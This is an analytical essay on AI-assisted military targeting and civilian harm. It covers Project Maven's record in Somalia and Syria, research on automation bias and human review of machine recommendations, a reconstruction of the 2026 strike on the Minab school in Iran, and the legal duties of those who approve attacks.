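In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an article for The Intercept and Airwars, Shabibi tried to get around this lack of records by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before the military introduced Maven there with those in the two years after. The military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. The comparison was possible because Airwars had been documenting alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

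| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher death toll per strike. With so few strikes, the rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

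The figures cannot show that Maven caused any of this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the comparison groups together all strikes after December 2017, whether or not they used it. Other things also changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

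The timing of the surge also suggests that Maven was not its only cause. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after Trump's designation, more than in the previous five years combined. Most or all of these strikes came before Maven arrived. They also fall within Shabibi's "before" period, which therefore mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* says that Airwars' broad criteria risk attributing other countries' attacks to the United States.

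Shabibi acknowledges other causes and writes that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish from the available cases. The article mainly concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion, but they don't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, the military would have to log which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

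### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how better detection can lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle carried a man named Barakat and two friends, who by his account were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results.

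As far as the published account shows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge separately, in the middle of a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. Without Maven, he might never have known there was anything to attack. However, the same ability could have saved lives if the software had detected a family that observers had overlooked beside a target.

### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

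The main reason to expect tools that propose targets to reduce civilian harm is that they can bring together more evidence about a target, and about the people near it, than an analyst has time to read. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate, though it found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting its model during operations. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Neither statement came with casualty figures that would allow a comparison.

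The most specific number in favour of such tools is the 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender, which its critics also cite. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* argues that 90 percent is far better than its author would have guessed, and that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen probably misidentified militants more often. This is an impression, but it is fair to ask how the tool compares with analysts working without software, since they also make mistakes. B. made a similar argument when he said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

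Even if software makes a target list more accurate, the total harm depends on how a force uses the time it saves. Suppose 80 percent of the targets on a list are correct when analysts work alone, and software raises this to 92 percent. In 1,000 strikes, the number of wrong targets falls from 200 to 80. But if the force uses the time saved to carry out 5,000 strikes, it hits 400 wrong targets. Above 2,500 strikes, it hits more wrong targets than the analysts' list would have produced in the original 1,000. Defenders of the larger campaign could answer that it also hits 4,600 real targets instead of 800, and might end the war sooner.

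The worked examples count only people whom the list misidentifies, but many civilians die because they are near a correctly identified target. A., one of the officers +972 interviewed, gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If ten such strikes kill everyone inside and one of the ten supposed operatives is really a civilian, 101 civilians die. With a perfect list and the same number of strikes, 100 die. Here, the decision to attack people at home affects the civilian death toll far more than the list's precision does. The officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, while the IDF says it weighs the expected harm separately for every strike. In the American-led campaign against Islamic State, by contrast, an attack expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of Central Command, according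 to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign.

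## Whether a reviewer still makes a judgement

Armed forces rely on human reviewers to find the wrong entries on a machine-generated target list. A reviewer can approve a proposal, which only lets it go forward, without judging it. Judging it means working out from the evidence what the target is, so that different evidence would have led to a different answer. An analyst who would have approved both a real depot and a carpenter's workshop mistaken for one has not judged either target.

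An approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer made a judgement or deferred to the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell reliance from independent agreement. A high approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason, since an ideal reviewer would approve 97 percent of a list if 97 percent of it were correct.

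A Spanish prison system shows how a review procedure can leave out judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that estimates whether inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and press one button to validate it or another to modify it, without recording a view of their own. They disagree with the software 3.2 percent of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 percent covers all assessments, including low-risk ratings that may well be right, so these figures are weaker evidence of poor review than they seem.

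Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel, sees a similar danger in the campaign against Iran. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he argues that people are still in the loop because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. But he worries that they "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". He gives no measurements, but psychologists have studied the problem in other fields for decades.

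### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, such as by approving a strike on a workshop because the software labelled it a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, such as when an officer doesn't look for families near a target because the software flagged none.

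*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) attributes automation bias to interacting technical, psychological, social and normative factors. It adds that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it in pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The measure is the weight of advice:

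weight = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (AI's estimate − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted its figure. The average was 0.51, so an expert who first said 40 percent and then saw the AI's 60 percent would typically end near 50. Experts moved further toward the AI's figure under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since averaging two equally good estimates usually produces a better one, but it becomes a problem if people move just as far when the AI is wrong.

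Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Some apparent aversion may have little to do with machines. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion, as people in older experiments did with human advice. The paper also reanalyses a 2022 experiment that labelled equivalent advice as coming from a person or an AI, and finds that people responded to both in much the same way.

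*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them withhold answers more often, but still less often than people without AI advice. In targeting, "I don't know" is often the right answer, and it normally delays or stops an attack.

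### West Point cadets and the general public

In the largest experiment on these effects in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The probability of changing it after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the recommendations were right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

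In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wing tip and tail, and practised on five images with feedback and no time limit. They then identified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer they usually received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers told them either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

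To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the image.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
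| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But the two groups were not equally good at the task. The public's practice score was 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

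These rates also understate how persuasive the AI was, because only someone who started with the right answer could switch to the wrong one. If participants' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 percent.

The last row of the table probably doesn't show algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way and conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so 44 percent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds in which it was right. Most cadets would already have given the correct answer in those rounds and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

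The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is the best evidence that they used advice sensibly. The public made no such distinction. It is unclear why the cadets did better. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The difference could come from how West Point selects its students, from how it trains them, or from timing, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

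The experiment was also an easier test than targeting review. It could not detect errors of omission. Its AI was wrong about half the time, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate, so a system that is usually right may be harder to supervise than the one the cadets saw. Most importantly, every participant answered before seeing any advice. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a machine's advice contradicts a view they already hold, but a reviewer who sees the machine's proposal first may never have formed one.

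### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Other experiments have varied when people see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to assess the guilt of three defendants, using witness statements and the verdict of a fictitious AI. The AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw its verdict before giving their own, and the rest gave theirs first. In the third case, the AI's wrong verdict reduced accuracy more when participants saw it first.

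Several other studies have found similar results. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong, though it still influenced them somewhat. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar effect in a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers. According to the paper, people who have committed to an answer may also be slower to accept a correction.

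People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can stick with a wrong answer even when the advice is correct. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 experiment, participants saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted the answer they had just given. They kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they did not perform significantly better or worse than participants who received advice in the usual way.

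Doctors may do better if they see the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85 percent and those who consulted it second scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Using only conventional resources, doctors scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped.

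These results are compatible. Answering first protects people from the machine's mistakes, but can stop them from benefiting when it is right. The better order depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. In targeting, wrongly accepting a proposal can kill a family, while wrongly rejecting one usually means a real target survives for now. That favours answering first, especially for targets that can wait. But none of these experiments used intelligence analysts or real target files.

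A reviewer is most needed when the machine is wrong, but the machine's advice may help least then. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

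### What happened to air defence crews

Air defence offers a longer record of people supervising machines that assess targets. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined incidents in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into monitors whose role is "minimal but impossibly complex". In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

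The clearest example is the Patriot, an American missile system that could engage targets automatically unless its crew intervened. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the system shot the jet down. Nine days later, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign, and they killed three airmen.

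The crews could refuse, but they did not know enough to see why they should. The US Army had become so confident in automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and experience. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the call on the Tornado. The Army already knew that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and that its equipment for recognising friendly ones was unreliable, but had not properly warned the operators. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, wrote that the legal requirement for a human decision could amount to little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

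The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. The display may have contributed, because the system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same data and concluded that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat plane.

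Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner. But according to Bode and Watts, the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. The crew misread correct altitude data under stress rather than distrusting a correct identification.

Two later cases provide less evidence about automation. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so its crew had little information about what they were shooting at. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. The crew had received repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not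 reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. It is uncertain whether either system was in automatic mode.

Bode and Watts selected these incidents because they were failures, so the incidents cannot show how often operators stop a wrong engagement. Targeting staff also usually have more than ten seconds to decide. The Patriot's history is still a useful warning for them, because people get less practice at assessing once a machine does the routine assessments, yet they need more expertise than before to recognise the unusual case it gets wrong.

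### Human error and the value of training

People often object that reviewers without machines also make mistakes, and the evidence supports them. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, the doctors scored only 75 percent without AI, and the cadets got almost a quarter of the practice images wrong with no time limit and no machine suggestions. So we shouldn't expect a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first to be perfect. The important question is how many of the machine's errors the reviewer removes.

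Experience helps, but a study of 27 radiologists suggests that it is not enough, which partly answers another objection, that the worst results come from untrained people. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

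| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The table compares results under wrong advice with results under right advice and has no baseline without advice, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled.

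*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-imaging decisions, found a stronger effect of training. The odds of automation bias were about 91 percent lower among doctors at the higher training level, although only 20 trainees took part. This and the West Point results make it likely that trained reviewers do better. Training may not work as well in targeting, because radiologists can often learn from later tests whether they were right, while targeting analysts may never find out who was in the building. An armed force may also cut training because it trusts the machine, as the US Army did with the Patriot.

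### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 90 percent of them are correct, leaving 100 wrong. If reviewers catch half the errors, 50 wrong targets go forward. If they catch a tenth, 90 do. The procedure is the same in both cases, and a person has approved every target that goes forward.

The time available limits what reviewers can catch. If ten people each work 12 hours on 1,000 proposals, they have 7.2 minutes for each one. That is enough to open the file and look at a few images, but probably not to trace where each piece of intelligence came from. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could review all 1,000 proposals in under six hours.

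Adding a second reviewer may barely reduce the number of missed errors if the number of staff stays the same. If each reviewer catches half of the errors that reach them, the second reduces the 50 errors missed by the first to 25. But with the same ten people, each reviewer has only 3.6 minutes per proposal. If the shorter time lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 50 to 30 percent, two reviews leave 49 errors, almost as many as one slower review.

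The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a mistake because the first missed it. That assumption fails when both read the same faulty record. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors are invisible to reviewers because the file itself is wrong, and that each reviewer catches five in six of the other errors that reach them. A single reviewer still catches half of all the errors, but adding more reviewers helps much less, because none of them can catch those 40.

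| Number of reviewers | Wrong targets left if errors are independent | Wrong targets left if 40 errors are invisible in the shared file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 42 |
| 3 | 13 | 40 |

Even a hundred reviewers could not get below 40 if they looked only at the file. The second reviewer may do worse than the table suggests, because seeing a colleague's approval can make them more likely to approve.

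Using software as the second reviewer does not guarantee independence either. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Its own list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases where it had received those answers, compared with 3 percent of matched cases where it had not. The AI's agreement with the doctor was therefore weak evidence that the doctor was right.

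A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be useful if she judges independently. Suppose the software labels 1,000 possible targets and gets 100 wrong. An analyst judges the same cases without seeing its labels and is right 75 percent of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she will disagree with it on 75 of the cases it got wrong and 225 of the 900 it got right. Staff could concentrate on those 300 cases, which contain three-quarters of the software's errors. But this would not catch errors in a record that both she and the software rely on.

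## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The leading explanation is an error in a shared record. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October, so most accounts of what happened inside the military come from unnamed officials. The evidence from the site is better, because journalists and human rights groups have studied years of satellite images, video of the attack and fragments of the weapons.

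### A base becomes a school

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence was built between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers nearby disappeared, that the building gained three public entrances and a sports field marked out on its asphalt, and that its walls turned blue and pink. According to Airwars (2026), Reuters found that the coloured walls were visible in satellite images by 2018, and also found a school website with photographs of pupils in class and an entry in a local business listing.

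The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. The New York Times notes that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report from June. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

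One analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. It is unclear what they looked at or whether any of them had a recent image.

### From the database to the strike plan

The platform that staff used to develop targets contained alerts about old intelligence, CNN reported in July. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Analysts could not update everything before the war began (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, The New Arab, 2026). Commanders went ahead anyway. CNN's follow-up later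 that month, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), cites two sources who attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

In September, Bloomberg described Maven's part in the strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its findings. Military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. The software had cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes. The sources said that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

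The published accounts do not explain why Maven recommended the school. An image-recognition model could have misclassified the building, or a language model could have summarised old documents about the base. But the building was a fixed site with an existing entry, so the software may have retrieved it along with other IRGC facilities and ranked the results. In that case, the recommendation would only have repeated an old human judgement.

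Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike. Nobody has publicly identified the commander who approved it or described what that person saw. It is also unclear whether anyone did the vetting, an optional check on the quality of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

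### The missiles and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. As news of the war arrived, the school began calling parents to collect their children. One mother received her call at 11:08, and her husband reached the school at 11:20, just as a missile struck. Staff moved some of the children into a prayer room for safety, but a missile hit that room too. The father and his daughter died.

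Weapons specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound, which makes a stray missile very unlikely and suggests that the weapons hit what the military had aimed them at.

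A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts differ:

| Source | Deaths reported |
|---|---|
| UN mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars, from names and other reports | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
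| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official total of 168 and includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars checked his list against independent sources, so a total close to 157 is more credible than the higher early figures. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs, although many reports called the building a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. Iran's education ministry and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* put the number of missiles at three.

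If the school had been the only wrong entry among 1,000 targets struck that day, the list would have been 99.9 percent precise, and the strike would still have killed 157 people.

### How the explanation changed

Suspicion first fell on Claude, partly because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had become public days before the strike. Defense One (2026) pointed out in March that Claude was only one part of Maven. Officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common wartime human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026) made the same case in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

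| Date in 2026 | Account | Sources | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary findings | Old DIA data that nobody had double-checked |
| 18 March | Albergotti | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People missed visible changes and public information |
| June | Los Angeles Times, via The Decoder | People familiar with the inquiry | An analyst's note stayed in an unconnected tool |
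| July | CNN, including Cohen | Three sources | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data |
| September | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes | People involved in the internal review | Staff trusted Maven too much and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site |

The later accounts all name outdated information as the first cause, so they mostly add causes to the March explanation. They conflict over the role of AI. Albergotti wrote that the early speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on file. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended such a fixed site.

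Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the review. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the attack and largely described usual practice, such as what reviewers "would have" done in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But unnamed sources can have an interest in any of these explanations. Blaming an old file protects the software and the commanders who relied on it, while blaming commanders protects the analysts who maintained the file. Lawfare argued early on that the Defense Department was at fault whether or not it had used AI.

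### What is established

The strongest evidence shows that an American missile hit a building that had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade. The claim that the targeting record was outdated is also well supported. The New York Times, CNN and the Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) all cited people with knowledge of the inquiry or the strike.

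The later details rest on fewer sources. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, which supports the account of the analyst's note. The report that warnings were bypassed comes from CNN's three sources, and the claims about Maven come from Bloomberg's. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't check these accounts against the logs of who opened the file, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

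Official statements have added little information. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress that his staff had examined 39 incidents reported by The New York Times and that only the school strike matched an American strike. He described the site as "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base", although the school had long been outside the base's fence. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have caused the strike.

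Lawmakers say an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigative report in April. A US official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the DIA's usual full review of the intelligence. The official said the investigation had replaced that review. CNN's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran may not have learned from the mistake.

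### Which failures were human

If the published accounts are right, neither "human error" nor "AI error" describes the whole sequence.

| Step | What went wrong | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the record | Nobody corrected the entry for about a decade | People, and a database that relied on manual updates |
| The 2019 note | The note never reached the target database | Database design |
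| Warnings about old data | Commanders went ahead despite them | People |
| Maven's recommendation | The software proposed a site with an outdated label | Software and database design |
| Review of the proposal | Staff trusted it too much and worked in a hurry | People and software together |
| Civilian-harm assessment | The specialists did not assess the site | People who cut the staff and limited the team's role |

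Part of the system worked at two of these steps. In 2019 a person recognised the change, but the databases failed to pass on the finding. Years later, software correctly warned that the intelligence was old, but people overrode the warning.

Maven's share of the blame depends on what its users saw. If the screen showed the school as a recommended target without the warning about its age, the software hid a reason for doubt. If the warning appeared beside the recommendation, the users disregarded it. The published accounts do not establish which happened, or even whether the platform with the alerts was part of Maven.

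The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is also hard to test, because nobody knows what they would have done with a list compiled by hand. An earlier mistake suggests they might have accepted that list too. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's workforce was "spread thin".

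The military might therefore have struck the school without Maven. The building was already on file as a target, next to a base of Iran's navy, one of the campaign's main targets. But faster software let staff propose many more sites in the time available, while checking old entries did not speed up to match. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures that, according to officials, the inquiry found. Time pressure could have made staff more willing to accept Maven's list, which itself made that pace of planning possible.

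### Would a person judging first have caught it?

An analyst asked to identify each building in a recent, unlabelled satellite image of the block would probably have recognised the school from its sports field, coloured walls and separate entrances. Journalists recognised these signs after the strike, but they already knew the building was a school. The analyst who flagged the changes in 2019 is better evidence, because nobody had yet drawn attention to the site.

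Judging the target before seeing Maven's recommendation would have helped the analyst much less if she had started from the database entry, because she and the software would have relied on the same old label. Albergotti's sources said reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. That may be why the earlier reviews left the entry unchanged.

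At 15 minutes per target, the comparison would take 250 hours for 1,000 targets, or about one working day for 31 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at combatant commands, so a planned campaign could probably have included at least the shorter check. The real workload would be larger because staff also study candidates that are never struck. Experienced people are also scarce. Shanahan, Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field and that he could barely find people for the work in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

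### Would more machine checking have caught it?

The Los Angeles Times reported a proposal to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A check designed to find schools could plausibly have caught the mistake, because the evidence was public, but the software the military actually used reportedly recommended the school as a target.

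More checks would have helped only if they also produced better warnings. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old intelligence, and public maps show a school or clinic at ten of them. A commander in a hurry may dismiss 600 similar alerts, especially if updating all the old intelligence would delay the war. Ten alerts marked "possible school" or "possible clinic" are harder to dismiss, and an analyst could spend an hour on each in little more than a working day. A person would still have to investigate, since an enemy could list a barracks as a school to protect it.

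Specialists in civilian harm might have found the school even if nobody had questioned its label, because they start by asking where civilians are. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping civilian presence before attacks, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that earlier American safeguards included teams that advised on the civilian environment. At Minab, such a team would have had reason to examine the school even if it had not been on the target list, because the military planned to strike buildings next door.

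These checks would have worked only if someone had held back the target while a person investigated the doubt. Amnesty counted 13 structures hit at the site, the school and 12 others inside the IRGC compound, which suggests that holding back the school would have made little military difference.

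## What the law asks of the person who approves

Any legal duty to hold back the strike on the school in Minab would come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and regulates attacks. The United States never ratified it, but many of its rules have become customary law, which binds states outside the treaty because states generally follow these rules and accept them as law. According to Just Security, the rules on precautions are among them, and Rona (2026) writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the United States does not dispute this.

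### The duties in the protocol

The protocol's main precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and therefore to the staff who develop a target as well as the commander who approves it.

| Duty | What it requires | What software can contribute | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care, Article 57(1) | Take care to spare civilians throughout an operation | Alerts about civilians nearby | Keep watching and act on the alerts |
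| Verification, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Evidence of what the target is | Carry out the other feasible checks |
| Choice of means, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | A comparison of weapons and their effects | Make the choice |
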